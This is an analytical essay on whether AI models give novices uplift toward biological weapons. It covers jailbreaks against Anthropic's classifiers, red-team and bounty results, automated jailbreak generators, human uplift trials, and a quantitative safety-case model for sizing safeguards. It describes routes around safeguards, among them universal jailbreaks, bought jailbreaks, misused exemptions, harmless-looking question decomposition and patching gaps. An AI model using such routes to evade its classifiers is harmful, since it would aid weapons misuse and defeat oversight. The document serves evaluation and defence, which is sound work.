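The most direct evidence on whether a jailbreak restores uplift is in an appendix. Anthropic recruited 24 people with backgrounds in science or engineering but no experience in biology, and split them into three equal groups. Each participant had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, another had a helpful-only model, and the third had a safeguarded model and a tool that automatically applied a jailbreak developed by an expert red-teamer. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans with a rubric they had written beforehand.

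The helpful-only group scored significantly higher than the other two. Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between the people with the jailbroken model and those with only the internet. It concluded that this jailbreak greatly reduced the model's ability, but said other jailbreaks might not.

With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between the jailbreak and internet groups. The gap between the jailbreak and helpful-only groups is more informative because it was large enough to detect even with so few people. Since participants did not have to find the jailbreak themselves, this comparison also isolates its effect on the quality of the help. However, the jailbreak group had technical problems at the start. Anthropic gave them a third day to compensate, helped anyone who reported errors, and confirmed that the tool produced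 relevant answers, but lost time or frustration might still have lowered their scores.

Later tests support Anthropic's warning about other jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how two attacks affected Opus 4's score on a difficult multiple-choice science test. The model scored 74.2% without an attack, 49% under the first attack and 32.3% under the second. Random guessing would score 25%, so the first attack left about half of the model's advantage over guessing and the second left very little. Cunningham and colleagues took this variation as a sign that attackers could probably find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

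### If a short exchange is enough

From this evidence, Anthropic estimated that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would exist on at most one day in every 5 to 10. It did not calculate this figure. It expected such jailbreaks to be difficult to find and quick to fix. It also thought few people would look for them, because the classifiers blocked only a narrow range of topics and legitimate users could apply for an exemption.

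How much protection this gives depends on how a novice would use the model. Over an eight-week project, access on one day in ten amounts to five or six days, and one day in five amounts to about eleven. If problems keep coming up in the laboratory and the novice can't continue without help, long gaps in access could stop the project. But a novice could also ask dozens of questions in one afternoon. If those answers are enough, the novice only has to wait for a day when a jailbreak is available and save what the model writes. The gaps would then delay an attack by about a week without making it much less likely.

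The argument therefore depends more on the assumption that novices need sustained guidance than on any of the test scores. If that assumption is wrong, the measures that act after a jailbreak appears lose much of their value, because the attacker may have finished before Anthropic notices and repairs the weakness. The jailbreak would also not have to be universal, since one that worked on a few important questions might be enough. Anthropic noted that the classifiers would still block many short requests and that a jailbreak might still make the answers worse, but conceded that it was harder to be sure of the reduction in risk in this case.

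It acknowledged that a novice might use the model to make a good plan in a short time and then carry it out alone, but it had no confident view on how likely this was. It provisionally left such threats out of its main analysis, on the grounds that someone with months to spend would benefit far more from continued advice.

Anthropic's own trials give some support to both sides. The trial that triggered the ASL-3 requirement lasted two days at most, and the helpful-only group in the appendix also had two days. People wrote significantly better plans in both, so brief access can provide some uplift. But every participant in the earlier trial made critical failures, so someone following one of those plans would probably need further help when it went wrong, as Anthropic assumed. Neither trial followed participants into a laboratory, so neither measured how much continued advice adds to a good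 plan.

In 2026 Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, reported that novices with access to several frontier models consistently outperformed people limited to internet search. The novices also did better than trained experts on several benchmarks. The models' refusals did not appear to keep them from most of the relevant information. This weakens the case for relying on refusals, but it is only indirect evidence about the classifiers, because benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test leave out some of the most hazardous material, which is what Anthropic designed its classifiers to block.

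Anthropic considered six other ways to get around its safeguards and thought all of them were unlikely. An attacker could find a private jailbreak, buy one, misuse a trusted customer's exemption, or piece together useful help from questions that seem harmless. The model's weights could also be stolen, then used by the thief or by someone who obtained a copy. Anthropic argued that an attacker would have to find a private jailbreak well before bounty hunters and other red-teamers did. This argument also assumes that the attacker needs sustained guidance, because someone who needed only a day of access would have to find the jailbreak only a day earlier than the red-teamers.

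### Newer classifiers and faster attacks

In February 2026 Anthropic compared its estimate with what had happened since the launch. It knew of no universal jailbreak against its upgraded classifiers that had been publicly available in that time, which was better than the estimated one day in ten. The firms it paid to search private forums had not found any either, although Anthropic noted that they might not have reached the places where people trade them. Its bounty programme now paid up to $45,000 and had averaged more than 100 active participants a month.

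Anthropic's record on repairs was worse. Jailbreaks it learned about privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped, and it was still working on the most recent one. Anyone who found the same weakness independently would have had more time to use it than the original argument assumed. Anthropic still assumed that an attacker would need sustained guidance, and again said it would be less confident if short exchanges were enough. The classifiers also protected only the traffic they ran on, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in coverage that lasted until April 2026.

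In older designs, one classifier checked the request and another checked the answer without seeing the request. Cunningham and colleagues improved on this by replacing the two with a single classifier that reads the request and answer together. To reduce computation, they then added a lighter first check that passes only suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier. In the final version, this first check uses signals from inside the model as it writes its answer.

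They tested four systems on eight CBRN questions and applied the same half-of-helpful-only standard to each, but changed the questions and payments between rounds. A jailbreak counted as "high-risk" only if it drew out answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
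| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

For the older pair, red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got answers to every question, and they reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. This is well below the 50-hour average in the public challenge. No one found such a jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours.

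The final system also had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks per query, but the numbers are too small to show that it is the most robust. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The reduction in computation is clearer, as the final system added only 3.5% as much as the older pair did. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

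The UK AI Security Institute has seen a similar increase in the difficulty of attacks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak models for certain kinds of malicious request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, described an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Yet the institute's testers eventually succeeded against every system. Seven hours of expert work is an obstacle for a novice working alone, but it would hardly delay a capable group that planned to spend months on a weapon.

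Hours of human work may also be becoming less useful as a measure of security. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic then built its own automated attacker and compared it with human entrants in its bounty programme, using eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. According to an October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the automated attacker beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programmes had run for weeks or months.

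Anthropic can use such a system to find weaknesses before an attacker does, which should help it fix them sooner. But its 2025 argument relied on jailbreaks taking skilled people many hours. Such people are scarce, and a bounty might persuade them to report what they find. If outsiders build similar tools, the time a human expert needs will no longer show how hard the safeguards are to break.

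## Trials that found no significant uplift

Anthropic put classifiers on Claude Opus 4 after tests that included a trial in which people wrote better plans with the model. Other researchers have compared people using a model with people using only the internet and found no statistically significant difference. Such a result may mean that the model adds little, that the trial was too small to detect the uplift, or that the model refused to help.

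### Two trials with 2023 models

The research organization RAND ran one of the first such trials. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how teams of three researchers, called cells, spent seven weeks planning a biological attack on paper. Each member could work for up to 80 hours. Twelve "red" cells worked on four scenarios, three to each, and most of these cells were meant to combine knowledge of strategy, biology and language models. For each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet and a model called LLM A, and one had the internet and a different model called LLM B.

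Eight experts each scored every plan from 1 to 9 for either biological or operational feasibility, discussed their scores and then scored the plans again. Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores with a geometric mean, so a very low score on either one pulled down the plan's overall score. Cells with a model averaged 3.30 and cells without one averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what the models could help with.

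Twelve plans are too few to support that conclusion. A 95% interval for the effect of a model, calculated from the published scores, runs from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Differences between teams may have mattered more than the models. Two extra cells that had a model but little knowledge of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25, two of the three lowest scores among all 15 cells. A third extra cell, of skilled jailbreakers, had the highest score, 5.24. Its plan did not go through the formal discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attributed the cell's biology score mainly to careful reading of academic papers.

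Both models also had safeguards. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. LLM B answered more readily, but its users lost time working around its refusals and checking its answers. The trial therefore provides little evidence of what a helpful-only version of either model would have added.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Only the biologists were given a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse. Everyone answered five questions about different stages of creating a biological threat, in a session of up to five hours. Graders scored the answers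 out of 10 without knowing which came from people with GPT-4.

The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky biology questions directly, while the students used the standard version. Experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with the model scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI judged none of the gains statistically significant, and found no evidence that GPT-4 saved time or made answers more innovative.

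The experts gained more than the students, perhaps because the students met more refusals, but the trial can't separate the effect of refusals from the effect of training. One automated check found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of student conversations and 1% of expert ones, and students spent some of their time trying to get around the safeguards. The experts also knew more biology and asked more detailed questions. The trial had no group of novices using a model that did not refuse, although developers worry most about such novices when they set thresholds for basic misuse.

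### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures, for five tasks and at two levels of expertise, which makes 50 comparisons. With 50 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 92%. OpenAI therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. If OpenAI counted all 50 comparisons, a result needed a p-value below 0.001 to be significant.

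Critics objected to the statistical correction for testing many unrelated questions, because the trial had one obvious main question, whether a model makes people more accurate. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that if it had tested only total accuracy, the difference would have been significant.

The correction makes a trial of this size much less sensitive. With 25 people in each group and no correction, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. With a significance threshold of 0.001, the difference has to be about 1.2 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects. It also pointed out that standard statistical methods are designed to avoid false positives, whereas a false negative may do much more harm in a test of dangerous capabilities. That is a good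 reason not to find the corrected result reassuring, especially as OpenAI wanted the trial to serve as an early warning.

Even an undisputed p-value would not show whether a gain of 0.88 points out of 10 is dangerous. OpenAI set a score of 8 as its level of concern, and more people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every question, though again the differences were not significant. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was not reassured by this analysis, because a real group could work together for much longer than one person in a study. He also argued that even a tiny effect could matter when the possible harm is so large, and that a safe result for GPT-4 is no evidence that GPT-5 is safe. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) advised readers to treat the RAND and OpenAI trials as guides for future research, not as definitive findings.

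### Novices in a laboratory

Both of these trials measured what people could write. OpenAI's participants found a lot of dangerous information online without a model, so the company thought that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to stop an attacker than a lack of information.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested laboratory work directly. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro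 and o3. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence, using non-pathogenic substitutes. Hong and colleagues gave them goals but no protocols. Participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

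Hong and colleagues preregistered their main measure, the completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Most of the other results favoured the group with models, which had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though no difference on a single task was significant in the full sample. The difference closest to significance was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because dropping people after random assignment can unbalance the groups and Hong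 and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four tasks after the introductory one, and for 21 of them, a larger share of people reached the step with models than without.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a model to the results of all five tasks together, an analysis they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above one.

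Records of participants' activity suggest why the gains were small. In the DNA task, models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate as the internet group. Two in five of them never uploaded an image, although they could have shown a model their cells. Those who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

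### Which safeguards were on

Hong and colleagues report that the models did not have safety classifiers enabled. Turning off a classifier leaves a model's refusal training in place, so these models were not necessarily helpful-only and may still have refused participants' requests.

Refusals were probably rare, because the tasks were ordinary laboratory work with harmless materials. A model with refusal training and a helpful-only version of it should answer most questions about such tasks similarly, so the trial is a reasonable guide to how much a helpful-only model from mid-2025 would have helped a novice learn basic laboratory skills. It is a poorer guide to the parts of a weapons project that a model would normally refuse to discuss, because the researchers deliberately excluded them. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and warned that their results may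 not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk.

### What an interval up to 2.62 leaves open

A trial's power is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues chose their sample size after pilot simulations, in which 18.8% of people completed the core sequence with the internet and 40.4% with models. About 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power to detect that difference. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than either set of figures implied, and only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

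With five successes in the internet group, the group with models would have needed 13 to reach significance, or about 2.6 times the internet group's success rate. Eleven successes would have been more than double that group's rate but would still have been reported as no significant difference.

A null result therefore doesn't show that the ratio is one. The interval for the core sequence includes both 0.24, which would mean that models cut the success rate by three quarters, and 2.62, which would mean that they raise it from 6.6% to about 17%. But it excludes a fivefold or tenfold increase, which is useful evidence on whether models have transformed what a novice can do.

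The interval's upper bound of 2.62 is below 2.8, the limit for acceptable uplift that Anthropic had applied to Opus 4, one of the models in the trial. Taken literally, this puts the mid-2025 models within the acceptable range. The interval also contains the 2.53-fold uplift that Anthropic measured for written plans with Opus 4, so the two trials do not contradict each other.

The literal reading is too generous, though, because the estimate of 1.42 describes a single task, while Anthropic was concerned with the whole process of acquiring a weapon. If a project has three necessary tasks and a model multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.42, the chance of completing all three rises by a factor of 2.9. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this compounding. Their estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. But a real project has steps that they did not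 test, and the models could help more or less with those than with the tested tasks.

Detecting a true doubling from 6.6% with 90% power would take roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part. It would cost less to choose tasks or measures that reveal more about each participant, as was recommended after a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

### Lessons from a ten-person pilot

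Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and asked them to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five people had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with ChatGPT completed the task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had completed the task.

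These results are consistent with uplift, as Romero-Severson and colleagues say, but also with chance. One person in the internet group succeeded on the first attempt, so the difference would have been significant in a one-sided test only if all five people with ChatGPT had done so. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates do not show what people could have done alone.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that researchers running uplift studies should record what happens at every stage rather than rely on significance tests, because people vary too much and trials are too small. They also recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a control group that mostly succeeds leaves little room for improvement.

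Hong and colleagues' trial shows the danger of going too far in that direction, because there is also very little to compare when almost nobody in either group finishes. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend dividing the work into separate parts and letting people start each part even if they failed the one before, which would help with both problems. In the larger trial, participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who failed to keep cells alive provided no information about how much a model helps with virus production.

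### A fourfold gain on computer tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the Scale AI study mentioned earlier, found much larger uplift with models from the same period. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on eight sets of questions and computing tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models could use several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. The models kept their safeguards, but 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

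There are reasons to be careful with the exact figure. Ten people without science backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and typically did one coding task each. Zhang and colleagues note that everyone knew which condition they were in, which may have affected the results. Most people doing the written tasks were paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers, which Zhang and colleagues give as a reason why few would have cheated. But it also gave people without a model less reason to keep working on a hard question. The novices outperformed experts on three of four benchmarks, but those experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI.

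Still, the lower end of this study's interval is 2.63, just above the upper end of the interval for a typical laboratory task. The two measure different things, so the comparison is loose, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

| Trial | Participants | Model | Task | With a model, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three | Two 2023 models with safeguards | Written attack plan | 3.30 against 3.52 out of 9 |
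| OpenAI, experts | 50 | GPT-4 without refusals | Written answers | 0.88 points higher out of 10 |
| OpenAI, students | 50 | Standard GPT-4 | Written answers | 0.25 points higher out of 10 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | ChatGPT o1 | Three-day laboratory task | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 at first attempt |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Mid-2025 models without classifiers | Eight weeks of laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core sequence |
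| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Several models with safeguards | Questions and computing tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |

### Why answers, plans and bench work differ

When the task is to answer a question, the model can do all of it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so a participant could do well by submitting the model's answers. Uplift on such a test mostly reflects the model's own knowledge, minus what the person loses by asking the wrong question or changing a right answer.

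Writing a plan requires more from the person, who has to decide what to ask, notice what is missing and fit the parts together. But the graders see only the written plan. OpenAI noticed that people with GPT-4 wrote longer answers with more relevant details, and thought this might be partly because people searching the internet may not write down every detail they find. A model can therefore raise a plan's score by more than it raises the writer's understanding.

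People working in a laboratory without a model can still watch procedures on video, and when their cells die, they know something went wrong and can try again. Over eight weeks, this lets the internet group catch up. The cell culture results fit this explanation, because people with models succeeded about six days earlier but the difference in final success was modest. At Los Alamos, the gap also narrowed after a second attempt. If models mainly save time on tasks that people can repeat, they would matter more to an attacker who has to work quickly or has few materials to waste than to one who has months to work.

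Models' inability to give people manual skill does not by itself explain the smaller uplift in the laboratory, though it is often offered as the reason. Suppose 20% of novices can find out what to do and half of those can carry it out, so 10% succeed. If a model raises the 20% to 80% without improving anyone's manual skill, 40% succeed, which is still a fourfold increase. The ratio falls only if the internet group can find out what to do in other ways, or if the model's help fails when people try to apply it. Hong and colleagues' records suggest that both happened. YouTube was the most popular source of help, and the models made frequent errors in the DNA task.

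### Should developers relax their requirements?

These trials can be read as evidence that developers require stronger safeguards than the evidence supports. Much of the case for strong safeguards comes from benchmarks and written plans, and the largest test of practical skill so far suggests that these overstate how much a model helps a novice. Hong and colleagues described average uplift on a laboratory task as probably modest. On this view, a developer should restrict access to a model only after showing that the model helps people do dangerous work, not just describe it.

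The opposite reading is that the trials were too small, or their models too old, to justify relaxing safeguards. The RAND and OpenAI trials used models from 2023, and only OpenAI's experts had a version without refusals. Hong and colleagues had little statistical power to detect a doubling, and gave participants only four hours of training in using the models. A later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), argues that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. However, it bases this conclusion on examples of what models can provide, which do not show how much a model adds to what users can already find on the internet.

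The two sides could accept the same numbers and still disagree, because the answer depends on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic's rule requires evidence of safety, so a non-significant result isn't enough. The whole interval has to fall below the limit, and the trial has to cover the relevant tasks with the model's full ability available. None of these trials meets that standard. If safeguards were required only after danger had been shown, none of the laboratory results would be strong enough to require them. The burden of proof also matters for Amazon's null results in three domains.

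The evidence is strongest against the claim that models from mid-2025 made novices many times more likely to succeed at basic laboratory work, and it becomes less useful with each new generation of models. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. They concluded that policy should change as new evaluations come in rather than rest on a fixed judgement about current models. But a laboratory trial takes months to run and analyse, so a developer that wants to release a model sooner has to rely on faster written tests and on laboratory results for older models.

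## A model for calculating how strong safeguards must be

An uplift trial can show that a model needs safeguards, but not how strong they have to be. If finding a universal jailbreak takes fifty hours of skilled work, the safeguards could be ample or very weak, depending on how many people want to misuse the model and how long they will keep trying. In May 2025, Anthropic declined to set a numerical target for its safeguards on Claude Opus 4. That same month, Clymer and colleagues proposed a way to calculate one. The group came mainly from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization; MATS, a research training programme; and the UK AI Security Institute.

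They propose a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. They imagine a developer whose helpful-only model could give novices meaningful help along one route to large-scale harm. The developer has to show that, with safeguards on, the model's residual risk stays below a threshold *T*, which could be expected deaths per year or an amount of financial damage.

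### Three curves

Clymer and colleagues measure almost everything in units of time. They define an attempt as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The longer an attempt lasts, the more likely it is to succeed. A helpful-only model reduces the time the novice needs, and safeguards add time because the novice has to get past them.

A time-cost curve gives the chance that an attempt succeeds, depending on how long it lasts. The developer needs one curve for people without the model, *p*₀(*t*), and one for people with the helpful-only model, *p*₁(*t*). The "willingness to pay" distribution, *f*(*t*), describes how long people keep trying. The safeguard evasion cost curve, *E*(*r*), comes from red-teaming and gives the time a person needs to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

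The expected harm per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from each success. The integral is the average chance of success across short and long attempts. The developer calculates *R*₀ from the curve for people without the model, and *R*₂ from a curve *p*₂(*t*) for people with the safeguarded model. The residual risk is

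*U* = *R*₂ − *R*₀,

and it has to stay below *T*. (The published formula for *R*₀ contains the helpful-only curve, evidently a misprint, since the accompanying text describes the risk without the model.)

Nobody can observe *p*₂ directly, so Clymer and colleagues derive it from the helpful-only curve. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day with the helpful-only model, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards on, the same requests also take *E*(*r*) days of evasion. The novice therefore makes the same progress, but later:

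*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*).

For example, if 30 requests take 30 days with the helpful-only model and getting them past the safeguards takes another 60 days, a 90-day attempt with the safeguarded model has the same chance of success as a 30-day attempt with the helpful-only one.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Each year 100 novices make an attempt. Of these, 70 stop after one month, 25 after six months and 5 after twelve. Each success counts as one unit of harm, and the developer has set *T* at 0.1 expected successes a year.

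| Length of attempt | Attempts a year | No model | Helpful-only model | Safeguards that cost 3 months | Safeguards that cost 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 25 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 5 | 1% | 3% | 2% | 1.3% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.075 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Uplift | | | 0.395 | 0.125 | 0.015 |

If the safeguards delay each attempt by three months, a six-month attempt leaves three months of useful work, which with the helpful-only model gives a 0.4% chance of success. A twelve-month attempt leaves nine months and gives a 2% chance. People who stop after one month never get past the safeguards. The uplift is 0.125, so the developer can't release the model. If the delay is five months, the uplift falls to 0.015, all of it from the five people who persist for a year, and the developer can release the model.

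The example treats the safeguards as a barrier that a person passes once, as with a universal jailbreak that keeps working. The equation also covers a delay that grows with each request. Suppose every month of useful work takes another month of evasion. A six-month attempt still loses three months, but a twelve-month attempt now loses six, and its chance of success falls to 1%. If two weeks of useful work is too little for the one-month group to succeed, the uplift is 0.075 and the model passes. Safeguards that people must evade again after each successful evasion therefore do more to slow the most persistent people.

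*E*(*r*) is a random variable because some people find a jailbreak much faster than others, so its average can be misleading. Suppose half the novices find one immediately, while the other half would need ten months and so use the internet instead. The average delay is five months, as in the last column of the table, but the uplift is about 0.20, twice the threshold. The developer needs to know how quickly the luckiest and most skilled people succeed, especially because one of them could post the method online.

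The formula can also make safeguards look too good. If they delay people by six months in the example, the calculated uplift is −0.025, which would mean that people are less likely to succeed with the safeguarded model than with no model. Some people might waste months on a jailbreak, but others would give up and go back to the internet. A cautious developer would use the higher of the two chances of success, with the safeguarded model or without any model.

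### Red-team hours, bans and patches

In the proposed test, the red team consists of members of the public in a bounty programme and contractors with a record of getting past safeguards. Contractors receive a wage, plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. None of them should own shares in the company, because a shareholder would benefit from the model's release.

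Red-teamers can try the requests in any order, and they see the score for each answer. They can also use any resource a novice could, including jailbreaks for sale. These rules should make them faster than a real novice, so their times give a cautious estimate of how long the safeguards would delay a novice. The developer plots the number of requests each red-teamer fulfils against the hours spent, then combines and extrapolates the curves to get *E*(*r*).

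The hours can be unreliable. In Anthropic's similar exercise in 2026, Cunningham and colleagues relied on participants to report how long each jailbreak took to develop. Self-reports are adequate for comparing two systems, but in the uplift model an error in the hours directly affects the estimate of risk.

Account bans need a separate test, because constant bans would interrupt the red team and make its results erratic. In the main test, the system tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that time for illegal methods that the team can't try. If a new account takes a week and the system would have banned someone eight times, the developer adds eight weeks to that person's time.

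The imagined developer also retrains its models every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice can use only a few answers a day, three in their example, because other work takes up the rest of the day. But a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list before the next update. The developer therefore patches the test system every 24 hours or after three successful requests, whichever comes first. If jailbreaks are rare, it can give variations of one jailbreak to several red-teamers to better estimate how well patching works.

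The delay depends heavily on how quickly the developer patches jailbreaks. As a rough example, suppose a novice needs 36 answers and takes 50 hours to find a working jailbreak, the average for those who completed Anthropic's public challenge. If nobody patches the jailbreak, the delay is 50 hours, or little more than a week of full-time work. If the developer patches each jailbreak after three answers and each new one takes another 50 hours to find, the novice needs 12 jailbreaks and 600 hours, or about three and a half months of full-time work.

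The calculation assumes that patches arrive on time and that the novice doesn't ask all 36 questions on the first day. Clymer and colleagues rule out such a burst by assuming that extra answers on the same day don't meaningfully help the novice.

### Responding before the risk reaches the threshold

A developer following this safety case would keep the red team working after release. If the estimated uplift is on course to exceed *T*, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In the invented example, a new jailbreak that cuts the delay from five months to four would raise the uplift from 0.015 to about 0.07. That is still below *T*, but a cut to three months would take it above, so the developer would have to respond when the delay drops to four.

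Clymer and colleagues used one month as a placeholder response time and tested it with a simulation. They started attempts at random times, then assumed that a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. Everyone kept their progress and continued at the speed the helpful-only model allows. In their example, the annual rate of harm took three months to pass *T*, so a one-month response was fast enough.

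Applying the same test to the invented numbers in the table leaves the developer less time to respond. A month after the jailbreak appears, people making one-month attempts have had the model's full help from start to finish, and the annual rate of uplift has risen from 0.015 to 0.085. The rate passes 0.1 after about six weeks, as six-month attempts begin to benefit. A developer that noticed the jailbreak three weeks after it appeared and then took a month to respond would be too slow. The available time depends heavily on how many people can succeed after a short attempt. Clymer and colleagues concede that their approach probably wouldn't work for threats that take only a few days, and leave these as an open problem.

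### The Principles behind the safety case

The safety case builds on the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025. Under its five-step process, a developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether all this is enough. The institute distinguishes three kinds of safeguards. System safeguards, such as classifiers, stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the model. Access safeguards, such as account bans, keep dangerous people away from it. Maintenance safeguards, such as patching, keep the other safeguards working over time.

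The AI Security Institute recommends that outsiders gather or assess the evidence, but its summary of the process gives no test for the final decision. It returned to this gap in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a post on the safety case, where it asked which measures of a safeguard's effectiveness a developer should use and what threshold on those measures corresponds to a given level of risk. The uplift model is one answer. The institute also mentions the alternatives of arguing that the AI model is not capable enough to be dangerous even without safeguards, or making society more resilient. In the uplift model, resilience would lower the chance of success or the damage from each success.

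### Which inputs anyone has measured

Most of the inputs come from experts' judgement.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Attempts a year, *a* | Expert judgement |
| Damage per success, *D* | Expert judgement |
| How long people persist, *f*(*t*) | Expert judgement |
| Success without the model, *p*₀(*t*) | Expert judgement |
| Success with the helpful-only model, *p*₁(*t*) | Expert judgement, using capability tests |
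| Requests a day, *Q* | Expert judgement, using capability tests |
| Time to get past the safeguards, *E*(*r*) | Red-team results, extrapolated and adjusted for bans |

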